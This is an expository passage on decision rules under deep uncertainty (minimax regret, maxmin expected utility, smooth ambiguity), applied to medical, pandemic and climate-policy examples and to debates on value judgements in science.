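In 1954 the statistician Herman Chernoff objected that, with three or more options, minimax regret can produce choices that no fixed set of probabilities would explain. The table gives the payoffs of three policies under two theories, with their largest regrets before and after policy *c* becomes available.

| Policy | Payoff under theory 1 | Payoff under theory 2 | Largest regret without *c* | Largest regret with *c* |
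|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 0 | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| *b* | 6 | 5 | 5 | 8 |
| *c* | −5 | 13 | – | 11 |

Without *c*, the planner chooses *b*. When *c* becomes available, the best payoff under theory 2 rises from 10 to 13, so the regret of *b* under that theory rises from 5 to 8. The planner switches to *a*, even though *c* has the largest regret of the three.

This does not happen under the other two rules. The expected payoffs of *a* and *b* do not depend on *c*, whatever probabilities a planner puts on the theories. A planner who uses maximin chooses *b* in both cases.

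The objection matters in politics because an official who favours *a* could get it adopted by proposing *c*, knowing that nobody will choose it. Dividing the population between policies reduces the effect but doesn't remove it. Without *c*, minimax regret assigns *b* to 6/11 of the population and *a* to the rest. With *c* available, *b*'s share drops to 3/11, even though nobody receives *c*.

Defenders of minimax regret reply that *c* is relevant even if nobody chooses it, because it shows that a payoff of 13 is achievable if theory 2 is true. A planner who chooses *b* therefore gives up more than it seemed. Manski answers more generally that a planner needs to choose well from the options that actually exist, and that consistency with choices from some other list has no value in itself. Savage's axioms would matter to a planner if someone showed that obeying them leads to better outcomes,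 but Manski says the theorists who study such axioms have not tried to show this.

Manski's answer is convincing when everyone agrees what the options are. But suppose *c* is a drug that regulators may not approve in time. The planner then faces a single decision, yet the choice between *a* and *b* depends on whether an unapproved drug that nobody intends to use counts as an option. A planner who uses minimax regret should at least check whether removing such an option changes the recommendation.

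### Where would the probabilities come from?

Bayesians have shown that doing without probabilities has drawbacks, but this does not settle which probabilities a planner should use. Gilboa, Schmeidler and the economist Andrew Postlewaite argued in 2009 that it can be more rational to admit having no good basis for a particular distribution than to invent one. They held that rational beliefs must be supported by reasons as well as consistent, and that these two requirements sometimes conflict.

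A poorly chosen prior, meaning the probabilities someone starts with before seeing the data, often does little lasting harm. If two people start with different probabilities but neither rules out the truth, enough data will usually bring them together. This fails under partial identification. By Bayes' rule,

P(dormancy | records) / P(progression | records) = [P(dormancy) / P(progression)] × [P(records | dormancy) / P(records | progression)].

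In the medical example, the two theories make the same predictions about the treated patients in the records, so the last ratio is exactly 1 and the odds do not change. A planner who starts with a 30% chance of dormancy will choose treatment, and one who starts with 50% will choose surveillance. More records of the same kind will not change either planner's odds, so the difference between their policies comes entirely from their priors.

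Bayesians can reply that a prior need not be arbitrary. Records of related diseases may support one theory, and the planner can ask specialists for their judgement. This is often good advice, and better than treating a remote possibility like a probable one. But the specialists may disagree, and Savage's theorem provides no rule for choosing among their judgements. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), in *Rejoinder*, acknowledge that Bayesian methods do not explain what makes beliefs reasonable or how people should form them.

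### Between one distribution and none

Planners often know something about which theories are more likely, but not enough to assign exact probabilities. *Ambiguity and the Bayesian Paradigm* (Gilboa and Marinacci, 2011) surveys several ways to model such beliefs. Suppose specialists put the chance of dormancy between 20% and 60%, and doctors can also offer the half dose from the earlier example. The table compares three rules.

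| Action | Score if mostly dormant | Score if mostly progresses | Expected score if dormancy is 60% likely | Lowest expected score if dormancy is 20% to 60% likely | Smooth ambiguity score if dormancy is 60% likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | 90 | 50 | 74.0 | 58.0 | 71.1 |
| Half dose | 80 | 62 | 72.8 | 65.6 | 72.2 |
| Full treatment | 65 | 65 | 65.0 | 65.0 | 65.0 |

A planner who accepts the most optimistic specialists' figure of 60% and maximises the expected score orders surveillance. One who uses maxmin expected utility considers the specialists' whole range and chooses the half dose, because its lowest expected score, 65.6, is higher than that of any other option. One who uses plain maximin ignores the specialists' figures and chooses full treatment.

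The recommendation from maxmin expected utility depends heavily on the pessimistic end of the range. If the lowest credible chance of dormancy were 10% instead of 20%, the half dose would score 63.8 and the planner would order full treatment. The end points of a range can therefore be almost as hard to justify as a single probability.

Levi's approach also uses a set of distributions, but it accepts an action only if that action has the highest expected utility under at least one of them, instead of judging actions by their worst case. Surveillance has the highest expected score when dormancy is more than about 55% likely, full treatment when it is less than about 17% likely, and the half dose in between. If the probability of dormancy ranges from 20% to 60%, Levi's test rules out full treatment and leaves the other two. The planner can then choose between them on other grounds, such as a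 wish to avoid bad outcomes.

The smooth ambiguity rule, which Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji published in 2005, uses a single set of weights but penalises actions whose results vary between theories. The planner chooses the action with the highest value of

∑ *μ*(*s*) *φ*(*w*(*c*, *s*)),

where *μ*(*s*) is the probability of theory *s*, and *φ* is a function that rises more slowly as welfare increases. If a theory itself involves chance, *w*(*c*, *s*) is the expected welfare that it predicts. A planner who uses this rule may therefore accept a gamble with known odds but dislike an equally large spread of results between rival theories.

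The last column of the table uses a logarithm for *φ* and converts the result back into health points. It assumes the same 60% chance of dormancy as the expected scores, but the half dose now beats surveillance because its two scores are closer together. As the planner's aversion to differences between theories increases without limit, the rule approaches maximin. The rule can therefore represent a range of attitudes to those differences, but it doesn't help planners who have no good reason for choosing 60%.

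Robust Bayesian inference deals more directly with priors that data cannot correct. Raffaella Giacomini and Toru Kitagawa published an influential version in 2021. The researcher uses an ordinary prior for everything the data can inform and considers every possible prior for the rest. In the earlier example of missing test scores, the share of all patients with low scores was 0.48 + 0.2*x*, where *x* was the unknown share of low scores among patients whose scores were missing. With unlimited data, a Bayesian who thought all values of *x* equally likely would report an average of 0.58 and be 95% sure the true share was between 0.485 and 0.675. A Bayesian with a different prior for *x* would report different figures.

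Under Giacomini and Kitagawa's approach, the researcher reports the range of averages from all the priors for *x*. With unlimited data, this range is the identified set, 0.48 to 0.68. Comparing it with the Bayesian's more precise answer shows readers how much of that answer comes from the data and how much from the prior. Christensen and colleagues' method for policy decisions divides the problem similarly.

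### Using several epidemic models

The COVID-19 pandemic forced governments to act while epidemiologists' models disagreed. In *Forming COVID-19 Policy Under Uncertainty*, Manski complained that researchers recognised the uncertainties in general terms but had not measured them well. *Uncertainty and decision-making during a crisis* (Berger, Berger and colleagues, 2020, the working version of a 2021 article) proposed that governments use formal decision rules to combine several models instead of committing to one.

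A planner who relies on models faces three kinds of uncertainty. A single model may predict a range of results because it includes chance events, such as who happens to meet whom. Different models may also make different predictions. And all the models may be wrong, since each one simplifies the world.

Their main example is a hypothetical decision about how long to close schools. Each extra week of closure costs more than the last, but three models disagree about the benefits:

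- In model 1, based on influenza, children do most of the spreading. Every week of closure brings the same benefit, and the best length is 20 weeks.
- In model 2, based on earlier coronaviruses, children hardly infect one another. Closing schools achieves nothing, so the best length is zero.
- In model 3, children spread the disease to some extent, and closure helps most at the beginning. The best length is 10 weeks.

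Berger and colleagues calculate what four decision rules would recommend.

| Rule | Weights on the models | Length of closure |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | equal | 10 weeks |
| Smooth ambiguity, with a logarithm | equal | 12 weeks |
| Maxmin expected utility | a set that includes equal weights and weights that exclude model 2 | 13 weeks |
| Maximin | none | 20 weeks |

Maximin recommends 20 weeks, the best length for model 1, because the epidemic does the most damage if that model is right. It ignores the fact that a 20-week closure would be pure loss if model 2 were right. Minimax regret is not one of the four rules. It would recommend 10 weeks if the cost of an extra week rises in proportion to the number of weeks already closed, which fits the published results. Ten weeks is halfway between the best lengths for models 1 and 2, and is also the best length for model 3.

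*Epidemic responses under uncertainty* uses a worst-case approach to argue for acting early. In its model, which combines an epidemic with the economy, infections grow exponentially, so a small error about the growth rate can make an enormous difference. A planner who wants to avoid the worst cases should therefore respond more decisively to the first outbreak. Some policy makers thought the opposite, that uncertainty about the virus was a reason to give more weight to the economic costs of lockdowns. Sims's question applies here too, because the strength of the recommended response depends on how bad a virus the planner is willing to take seriously.

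Berger and colleagues suggest that governments include a decision analyst among their advisers and use the rules to test decisions, not to make them. Two of the researchers explain in IESEG's *Closing schools* (2021) that policy makers can reach a tentative decision by any mixture of intuition, expert advice and modelling, and then ask whether a formal rule could justify it. If none could, they may have made a mistake. The exercise also gives them something to show a later inquiry.

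In the school example, this test is fairly easy to pass. A minister could use the smooth ambiguity rule to defend any closure of 10 to 20 weeks by claiming the right degree of aversion to uncertainty. A closure of 30 weeks would fail, because it is worse than 20 weeks under all three models.

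## What happens when the method is applied to climate policy?

A government that cuts greenhouse gas emissions faster spends more on the cuts but limits the damage from warming. Economists weigh the spending against the damage with integrated assessment models, which combine a climate model with estimates of what emission cuts and warming would cost the world economy. The best known is William Nordhaus's DICE. A planner who knew that one such model was correct could use it to calculate the best path for emissions. But climate scientists have built several dozen climate models, and they give different estimates of how much warming a given amount of carbon will cause.

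### Why are there so many climate models?

All climate models start from the same kind of equations for the large-scale movement of the atmosphere. Computers can solve these only approximately, so each research group chooses how to divide the globe into cells and time into steps. It also has to approximate processes that nobody fully understands, such as how clouds form and how heat passes between the land and the air. DeCanio, Manski and Sanstad (2022), in *Minimax-Regret Climate Policy With Deep Uncertainty in Climate Modeling and Intergenerational Discounting*, regard the resulting models as different but credible.

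Research groups run the same experiments on their climate models as part of the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), whose phases include CMIP5 and CMIP6. Researchers often average the projections from whichever models the groups submitted, giving each model equal weight. The climate scientist Reto Knutti called this practice "model democracy" in 2010.

Averages tend to reproduce the past climate better than a typical single model does. Manski points out that this may be a matter of algebra. If the models' forecasts *x*ᵢ have the average *x̄*, and the true value is *y*, then

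(*x̄* − *y*)² = average of (*x*ᵢ − *y*)² − average of (*x*ᵢ − *x̄*)².

The last term is never negative, so the squared error of the average forecast can't be larger than the average squared error of the models, even if the forecasts are made up. Suppose one model predicts 2°C of warming, another predicts 4°C, and the truth is 4°C. The average forecast of 3°C has a squared error of 1, while the models' squared errors are 4 and 0, which average 2. The average forecast is therefore more accurate than the models are on average, but less accurate than the second model.

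### Should some models count for more?

Many climate scientists prefer to weight some models more heavily than others. Brunner (2021) illustrates a scheme that weights models by performance and independence. A model's weight falls as its simulations get further from observations, so a model of Westeros, the continent in *Game of Thrones*, would get a weight of zero. If the same model appears twice, each copy gets half the weight. Independence matters because research groups borrow code from one another, so their models may share its errors.

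The case for weighting became stronger with CMIP6, because some of its models project very high warming. Equilibrium climate sensitivity, the warming that eventually follows a doubling of carbon dioxide, ranges from below 2°C to above 5.5°C across the CMIP6 models. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, concluded in 2021 that the true figure is likely to be between 2.5°C and 4°C. It based this range on observations and evidence about ancient climates as well as on models.

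RealClimate (2021), a blog by climate scientists, explains how the IPCC handled the hot models. To project global temperature, the IPCC checked the models against observed warming and gave less weight to those with sensitivities outside the assessed range. It still used the hot models to map what the world would look like at 2°C or 4°C of warming, whenever that warming occurs. One IPCC chart shows simulations from 39 CMIP6 models beside a separate range from an emulator, a much simpler model that scientists can tune to the evidence.

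*Is your ensemble of CMIP6 models consistent with IPCC AR6?* (Humphrey, Merrifield and Knutti, 2023) makes this approach easier to copy by offering a way to calculate weights for whatever models a user has.

Römer, Huang and Römer (2025), in *Using CMIP6 temperature emulators for optimal climate policy under model uncertainty*, defend keeping the hot models. The climate varies by chance, so the same emissions could have produced somewhat different temperatures in the twentieth century, and a model that misses the recorded temperatures may still be right about how the climate works. There is also no agreed formula for weighting the models. The IPCC concluded in its 2021 report that "no universal, robust method for weighting a multi-model projection ensemble is available".

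Römer and colleagues also calculated how much the weights matter for policy. They built fast approximations of 31 CMIP6 models and put them into a version of DICE. A planner who trusted a single model would stop all industrial carbon emissions between 2050 and 2120, depending on the model. A planner who weighted all the models equally and maximised expected welfare would stop them in 2075. Weights based on past performance favoured cooler models and slowed the cuts. A planner with equal weights and a strong aversion to bad outcomes would stop emissions in 2060, but performance weights greatly reduced the effect of this aversion because they give less weight to the hot models that a cautious planner worries about most.

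The evidence against the hottest models seems good enough to justify giving them less weight in a forecast, but not to show that they are impossible. Minimax regret can't take this difference into account, just as it couldn't with the unlikely dormancy theory in the medical example.

### Six models and six policies

Manski, Sanstad and DeCanio (2021), in *Addressing partial identification in climate modeling and policy analysis*, propose dropping the weights. They treat the disagreement between climate models as partial identification and use a set of credible models as the state space. In their example, they take six CMIP5 models and find the path of emission cuts that would be best if each model were right. They then choose among the six paths by minimax regret, where regret is the extra cost of a path compared with the best path for the model that is right.

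To make the calculation manageable, they reduce each climate model to one number, *m*, and assume that warming equals *m* times cumulative carbon emissions. If *A* is the amount of carbon cut in a given year and *T* is the warming, the best path for a model minimises

∫ ½(*αA*² + *βT*²) e^(−*δt*) d*t*,

where *α* sets the cost of cuts, *β* sets the damage from warming, and *δ* is the discount rate, which reduces the weight of later costs. Manski and colleagues conclude that a planner can reach a single, nearly optimal decision without averaging the projections.

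DeCanio and colleagues used the same six models in 2022 and published a full table of regrets. The entries for a 2% discount rate, with middle values for *α* and *β*, show how the method works when only the climate model is uncertain. The regrets are discounted costs in the model's own units.

| Path that is best for | Warming per 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon | Regret if the coolest model is right | Regret if the hottest model is right | Largest regret |
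|---|---|---|---|---|
| GFDL (coolest) | 1.57°C | 0 | 0.332 | 0.332 |
| BCC | 1.86°C | 0.033 | 0.111 | 0.111 |
| FIO | 1.94°C | 0.048 | 0.079 | 0.079 |
| Hadley | 2.29°C | 0.141 | 0.005 | 0.141 |
| IPSL | 2.36°C | 0.163 | 0.001 | 0.163 |
| MIROC (hottest) | 2.44°C | 0.186 | 0 | 0.186 |

The planner chooses the path for FIO, a model near the middle. In the worst case, this path costs 0.079 more than the best one, whereas making no cuts could cost 7.4 more. Removing MIROC, the hottest model, would lower the worst-case regret to 0.058 but leave the choice unchanged. In this small example, at least, the planner does not need to settle whether to exclude it.

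The sensitivities in the published list range from 0.00157 to 0.00244 and are mislabeled as degrees per teraton of carbon. A teraton is 1,000 billion tonnes, more carbon than humanity has ever emitted by burning fossil fuels, and the label implies that emitting that much would warm the planet by less than 0.003°C. The values make sense per gigaton, or billion tonnes, which is the unit DeCanio and colleagues use for emissions. The mistake seems to affect only the label.

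### Adding the discount rate

Damage from today's emissions will continue for centuries, so its present value depends heavily on the discount rate. A million dollars of damage a century from now counts as about $370,000 today at a rate of 1%, and as about $1,000 at 7%. When DeCanio and colleagues' model uses a climate model close to Hadley, not cutting emissions costs one and a half times as much as the best policy at a rate of 5%, and twelve times as much at 1%.

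Economists often derive the rate from a formula that Frank Ramsey published in 1928:

*δ* = *ρ* + *ηg*.

Here *g* is the growth rate of consumption, *ρ* is how much less a planner values people's welfare because they live later, and *η* measures how much less an extra dollar is worth to richer people. With *ρ* = 1%, *η* = 1.5 and *g* = 2%, the discount rate is 4%. Future growth is an uncertain matter of fact, but *ρ* and *η* are ethical judgements. Nicholas Stern's 2006 review for the British government set *ρ* at 0.1% and recommended fast, deep emissions cuts. Nordhaus used a much higher *ρ* and recommended a slower start.

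DeCanio and colleagues considered every whole-percentage rate from 1% to 7% rather than choosing one. Combining these seven rates with six climate models gave 42 states of nature. They compared 43 policies: the best path for each state, plus making no emissions cuts. They repeated the exercise for nine combinations of *α* and *β*, covering cheaper and more expensive cuts and milder and more severe damage.

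In all nine settings, minimax regret selected a path designed for a 2% rate. The climate model behind the path varied, but it was always one of the three hottest. Peak warming stayed below 2°C in seven of the nine settings, even if the hottest model was right. It reached 2.2°C and 2.7°C in the other two, where cuts were most expensive.

The table shows why the rule selects 2% in the middle setting. All the policies except the last are paths designed for the IPSL model.

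| Discount rate behind the policy | Regret in the state with the hottest model and a 1% rate | Regret in the state with the coolest model and a 4% rate | Largest regret in any state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.001 | 0.497 | 0.505 |
| 2% | 0.273 | 0.270 | 0.273 |
| 3% | 0.919 | 0.140 | 0.919 |
| 5% | 2.854 | 0.029 | 2.854 |
| 7% | 5.128 | 0.002 | 5.128 |
| No cuts | 44.201 | 0.202 | 44.201 |

Under the 2% policy, the regret from cutting too little nearly equals the regret from cutting too much. The policy's largest regret, 0.273, is still more than three times the 0.079 the planner faced when only the climate model was uncertain.

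### Does the 2% result hold up?

DeCanio and colleagues present their finding as a new reason to use a low discount rate, but the finding depends heavily on the lowest rate they considered, 1%. If the 1% states are removed from their published table, minimax regret selects a path for a 3% rate and the Hadley model. A planner who thinks 1% is too low to be credible would therefore get a different answer, and a planner who included a rate below 1% probably would too.

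Low discount rates have so much influence because they make all future costs look bigger. If the hottest model is right, making no cuts has a regret of 44.2 at 1% and only 0.1 at 7%. Multiplying each regret by its discount rate would express it as a share of the discounted value of a constant world output. On that scale, the rule again picks 3%.

This matters more because much of the disagreement about the rates is about values, so there may be no true rate for later evidence to reveal. DeCanio and colleagues offer two defences of treating such disagreements as states of nature. First, a planner who wants to follow the public's values may not know what they are, which is a factual uncertainty. Second, if people simply disagree, minimax regret limits how far the policy can fall short by anyone's standards, which might make it widely acceptable. They accept that when disagreements are sharp,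 modelling policy as a political game may be more realistic.

The first defence is reasonable, but the second is weaker because people who discount heavily can rarely have a regret large enough to affect the choice. The table shows that someone who discounts at 4% and trusts the coolest model would prefer no cuts (a regret of 0.202) to the policy that minimax regret selects (0.270). That person seems to have little reason to regard the rule as a fair compromise.

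The paper's abstract measures warming from 1900–10, but its description of the model measures it from the planner's starting year. In two of the nine settings, peak warming is about 1°C or less, which is less than had already occurred by 2022. The figures therefore make more sense as warming after the planner's starting year. If that is right, total warming since 1900–10 would exceed 2°C in nearly every setting.

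Several other features of the study limit what a government could take from it:

- The six climate models are from CMIP5, and most are on the hot side. In 2021 the IPCC's best estimate was 1.65°C of warming per 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon, and five of the six models are above that. The comparison is rough, because the IPCC's figure counts only the warming from carbon dioxide.
- Emissions without any policy follow an extended version of RCP 8.5, a scenario with very heavy use of fossil fuels that many researchers now consider unlikely. With no cuts, warming under the Hadley model eventually reaches 14.7°C. That implies about 6,400 billion tonnes of carbon. In 2013 the IPCC endorsed the proportional rule for warming only up to about 2,000 billion tonnes.
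- The planner commits to a path at the start and never revises it, although warming peaks 118 to 149 years later. A real government could apply the rule again as it learned more about the climate, as in Manski's adaptive version of minimax regret.
- Apart from making no cuts, every candidate is the best path for some state. A compromise path that isn't the best for any state might have a smaller largest regret, just as the half dose did in the medical example.

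Dominitz and Manski (2026), in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, add that nothing justifies believing that one of the six models is correct. The study is a useful demonstration that the calculation can be done, but it doesn't establish that 2% is the right discount rate. Its clearest lesson is that the choice of discount rates can matter more than the choice of climate models.

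### A list of 100 models

Rennels, Errickson and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*, apply minimax regret to a much longer list of 100 integrated assessment models. The list covers every combination of five scenarios for population and economic growth, two climate models, five damage functions and two versions of the cost of cutting emissions. As in the earlier studies, the candidate policies are the best ones for each model.

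Minimax regret selects a policy that ends net carbon dioxide emissions by 2050. About 80% of the candidate policies take longer, and 30% don't reach net zero until after 2100. Warming under the chosen policy peaks at 2.2°C on average across the 100 models, with a range from 1.8°C to 2.6°C. A planner who gave the models equal weight and maximised expected welfare would reach net zero nearly thirty years later.

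The result arises because emitting about 500 billion tonnes of carbon too much causes, on average, four times as much regret as emitting the same amount too little, and fifteen times as much in the worst cases. The largest regrets arise when warming slows economic growth permanently instead of reducing output one year at a time. Economists disagree about whether it does, so a planner who uses minimax regret is largely insuring against one disputed theory of damage. Rennels and colleagues suggest that research on damage and future economic growth would change the recommendation most.

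Aversion to large regrets may not explain all of the thirty-year gap. The policy with the smallest average regret also reaches zero in 2050. Yet with equal weights, minimising average regret should be the same as maximising average welfare, because

average regret = average of the best achievable welfare − average welfare of the policy,

and the first term on the right is the same for every policy. The likeliest explanations are that Rennels and colleagues chose the regret-based policies from their list of 100 but let the expected-welfare policy follow any path, or that they converted welfare into other units to measure regret. In either case, part of the gap would reflect how they set up the comparison.

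Like the earlier studies, this one leaves out learning. It also includes few theories about the cost of cutting emissions, because few were available in a usable form. But it no longer relies on six old climate models or a single emissions scenario, and its results still support fast cuts. The general case for caution is therefore more convincing than any particular date or discount rate.

### Two American reports

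In the United States, the argument has been about whether the federal government should regulate greenhouse gases at all. In 2009 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) found that these gases endanger public health and welfare. This "endangerment finding" became the legal basis for federal climate rules under the Clean Air Act. The agency proposed to withdraw it in 2025, and two conflicting reports on the science followed within months.

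In July 2025 the Department of Energy released a report by five researchers known for dissenting from mainstream climate science. They agreed that the planet is warming but argued that the warming might do less economic damage than commonly believed, and that very aggressive emissions cuts could do more harm than good. In September a committee of sixteen researchers published a report for the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine. They concluded that the 2009 finding "was accurate, has stood the test of time", and that the evidence for it is now even stronger.

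In *Credible Climate Planning Under Uncertainty*, Manski (2026) criticises both groups for incredible certitude and for failing to weigh costs against benefits. The National Academies committee described the harm from climate change mostly qualitatively and did not discuss the cost of cutting emissions. The Energy Department's group emphasised that cost and played down the harm. Manski credits the Energy Department's group with discussing uncertainty quantitatively, but accuses it of a "relentless effort" to portray mainstream research as biased.

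He also objects to its claim that American regulation is pointless because it would have too small an effect on the global climate. Mainstream researchers see the same small effect as a reason for countries to act together.

The criticism of the National Academies committee is fair if someone wants to use its report to set an emissions limit. But the committee's task was to review whether greenhouse gases endanger Americans. As Manski acknowledges, this is a yes-or-no question, and the answer does not depend on the cost of reducing the danger.

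Manski calls the two reports an example of "dueling certitudes", meaning contradictory predictions that rest on different assumptions, but some of the statements he lists as contradictory could both be true. The Energy Department's group wrote that popular scenarios exaggerate future emissions, while the committee wrote that estimates of carbon dioxide emissions are fairly certain. The committee was describing estimates from records of fuel consumption. Similarly, extra carbon dioxide can help crops grow while heat and drought damage them, but a planner needs to know the net effect, which neither statement provides.

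When the reports do conflict, the evidence may still favor one side, because anyone who wants to delay a policy can commission a report that disagrees with the mainstream. In September 2025 more than 85 climate scientists, led by Andrew Dessler and Robert Kopp, published a review of over 400 pages in which they accused the Energy Department's group of citing research selectively and misrepresenting it, and judged its report unfit to inform policy. Zeke Hausfather, whose research had found that past climate models predicted warming well, complained that the group had ignored this conclusion and used one supplementary figure to cast doubt on models. The American Meteorological Society also published a critique.

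The group's complaint about overly sensitive models is partly out of date for the same reason. Some CMIP6 models do project too much warming, but the IPCC had already allowed for this in its 2021 temperature projections.

In January 2026 a federal judge ruled that the Energy Department had broken the law on advisory committees when it set up the group. The following month the EPA repealed the endangerment finding, mainly on the legal argument that the Clean Air Act does not let it regulate vehicle emissions to address global climate change. Because that argument is legal, the repeal does not show that the science had become less certain. Health and environmental groups and a coalition of states challenged the repeal in the federal appeals court in Washington, but a ruling may not settle any scientific question.

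The dispute also extended to judges' reference material. In December 2025, the Federal Judicial Center, which trains federal judges, published a chapter on climate science in its manual on scientific evidence. Twenty-seven Republican state attorneys general asked the center to withdraw the chapter, partly because they thought advocates had written it. The center removed it eight days later.

One passage in the Energy Department's report comes close to the analysis Manski wants. It says that no controls on carbon dioxide are economically justified if climate sensitivity is below 2°C, that the traditional estimate of 3°C justifies some action, mostly later this century, and that a value above 4.5°C makes immediate, aggressive controls more imperative. These thresholds depend on a discount rate and a theory of damage, so a planner shouldn't treat them as fixed. But even if they are right, they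 don't support doing nothing, because the IPCC considers it very likely that sensitivity is between 2°C and 5°C, and no value in that range would justify having no controls. Values near the top of the range would call for aggressive controls.

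## Who decides which theories are credible?

Adding one theory to a planner's list can reverse the recommended policy, so the people who draw up the list have a lot of influence. Suppose a government has to decide whether to act against a pollutant now or wait. The table shows invented costs for each option, in billions of dollars, under three theories about the pollutant.

| Option | Harmless | Moderate harm | Severe harm |
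|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Wait | 0 | 4 | 15 |

If the planner lists only the harmless and moderate theories, the largest regret is 2 for acting and 1 for waiting, so the minimax regret choice is to wait. If the planner adds the severe theory, the largest regret from waiting rises to 10 while that from acting stays at 2, so the choice changes to acting. To minimize its largest regret, a government that can act in part of the country would act in a third of it with the shorter list and five sixths of it with the longer one.

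The severe theory has this effect no matter how unlikely it is. A planner who used probabilities and thought the other two theories equally likely would act only if the severe theory had more than a 1 in 21 chance (about 4.8%) of being true.

If the list of credible theories includes the severe one, disputes over whether to include the moderate one don't affect the choice. Under maximin, the government should act either way, because waiting has the higher worst-case cost. But a company that wants the government to use minimax regret and wait has to get the severe theory excluded. Campaigners who want action would gain most from excluding the harmless theory, since acting is cheaper under the other two.

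### Manski's division of labour

Manski wants society to supply the welfare function and researchers to supply the state space. The economist Paul Samuelson took a similar view of values in 1947, when he wrote that economists may study the consequences of value judgements they do not share. In the pollution example, the public or its representatives would decide how to weigh illness against money, and toxicologists would decide whether the severe theory belongs on the list.

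The toxicologists need a standard of credibility, and Manski admits that he cannot fully define one. He suggests that a prediction is credible if it rests on well-supported assumptions and sufficient data, but points out that "well-supported" and "sufficient" then need defining. The *Oxford English Dictionary* defines "credible" as "believable" and "believable" as "credible". Manski concludes that the concept "may defy deep definition", though he insists that the state space is not arbitrary.

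He illustrates this with a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Everything we have seen so far fits both the theory that green things will stay green and the theory that they will all turn blue next year. A scientist who knows how colour depends on light, and assumes that the physical properties of objects are stable, can reasonably find only the first theory credible.

This case is easy because nearly everyone shares the scientist's background knowledge, but toxicologists who disagree about a pollutant may not share the relevant assumptions. The Law of Decreasing Credibility does not specify how much credibility is enough.

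Manski's division of labour is also less clear in practice. He reports that economists usually choose welfare functions themselves, relying on guesses about public values, studies of people's preferences and mathematical convenience. He allows that convenience may influence the choice of state space too.

### Do scientists have to accept hypotheses?

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether scientists can do their work without making value judgements. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that they cannot. Scientists accept and reject hypotheses, but evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so they have to decide when the evidence is strong enough. Rudner thought this decision depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, we should demand more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles is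 sound. He also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's physicists had needed to be that the first atomic explosion would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction.

Expected utility gives a formula for this, which Stamenkovic, in *The gap and the error arguments for values in science*, adapts from the philosopher Isaac Levi. If *a* is the loss from wrongly accepting a hypothesis and *r* is the loss from wrongly failing to accept it, a scientist should accept it when its probability is above

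*a* / (*a* + *r*).

If wrongly declaring a drug safe is as bad as wrongly withholding it, the threshold for declaring it safe is a 50% probability that it is safe. If wrongly declaring it safe is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 99%.

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, drew the opposite conclusion from the same reasoning. Suppose tests make it 97% likely that a batch of polio vaccine contains no live virus. A vet may need to be only 90% sure of this to give it to pet monkeys, while a doctor may need to be 99.9% sure to give it to children. (The percentages are invented, but the example is Jeffrey's.) A scientist would mislead the doctor by accepting the hypothesis and the vet by rejecting it. Jeffrey concluded that scientists should report the probability without accepting or rejecting the hypothesis, and leave the doctor and the vet to apply their own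 values.

Rudner had anticipated this reply, arguing that a scientist who reports a probability of 97% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 97%. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept that hypothesis either, but he considered this one of the most serious objections to his view. He also admitted that nobody had a satisfactory theory of how evidence determines probabilities, and that physics textbooks present Maxwell's equations as laws without saying how likely they are to be true.

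Jeffrey's 1956 paper counts against Manski's claim that neither philosophers nor statisticians who study hypothesis testing had recognised that a decision maker need not accept one hypothesis and reject the others. Rudner had assumed that scientists must do so, but Jeffrey denied this in the paper, which he wrote at Carl Hempel's suggestion. He quoted the statistician Bruno de Finetti, who had warned against confusing the choice of an action with the acceptance of a hypothesis. Manski does not cite Jeffrey. He names Hempel as someone who made Rudner's assumption, but according to Stamenkovic, Levi's 1961 classification put Hempel alongside Jeffrey, among those who thought scientists only assign degrees of confirmation.

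Manski's proposal still goes further than Jeffrey's, because it does not require probabilities. Biddle (2013), in *State of the field*, shows why this might be an advantage. He imagines that half the experts on a chemical give one theory a 75% chance of being true and its rival 25%, while the other half reverse the figures. Both groups have the same evidence and neither has made a mistake. They most likely started with different probabilities, and Biddle argues that moral and political views can influence those. If the regulator asks only which theories are credible, both groups can give the same answer.

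### Is listing a theory a way of accepting it?

Rudner's reply to Jeffrey can also be used against Manski. Researchers who tell a planner which theories are credible have accepted the hypothesis that one of those theories is true.

Listing several theories as credible commits researchers to much less than accepting one would. Suppose a pollutant has a 60% chance of being harmless, a 36% chance of doing moderate harm and a 4% chance of doing severe harm. Researchers who accept the theory that it is harmless have a 40% chance of being wrong. If they also list the theory that it does moderate harm, they have only a 4% chance of leaving out the true theory. But the theory they leave out is the one under which waiting would do the most harm.

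The probability below which researchers can safely exclude a theory therefore depends on the cost of ignoring it. With the original costs, and the other two theories equally likely, a planner minimising expected cost can ignore the severe theory if its probability is below 4.8%. If waiting would cost 105 billion dollars under that theory instead of 15 billion, the threshold falls to about 0.5%. If toxicologists excluded every theory with less than a 5% chance, their cutoff would be about right in the first case but about ten times too high in the second. They can't tell which case they are in without knowing the welfare function, so they can't draw up the list of credible theories independently of society's values.

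Researchers can't avoid the problem by listing every theory that fits the data. If the pollutant is harmless, a government that acts because of a far-fetched theory wastes 2 billion dollars. And if researchers have no standard for excluding theories, someone can always invent a theory under which acting is disastrous and another under which waiting is. The minimax regret choice would then depend on which of these theories was more extreme.

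### Value judgements in the data

Values may also influence the data from which researchers derive the list. Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, examined a 1978 study in which Richard Kociba and other toxicologists at Dow Chemical gave rats dioxin for two years. Regulators relied heavily on the study. Pathologists have examined the same slides of the female rats' livers at least three times and counted different numbers of tumours each time. The second count, in 1980, was for the Environmental Protection Agency, and the third, in 1990, was for the paper industry. The seven pathologists who did the third count could not agree on every slide, so they took majority votes. The article reporting their results described agreement among four of the seven as "consensus". The new count led Maine to relax its regulations.

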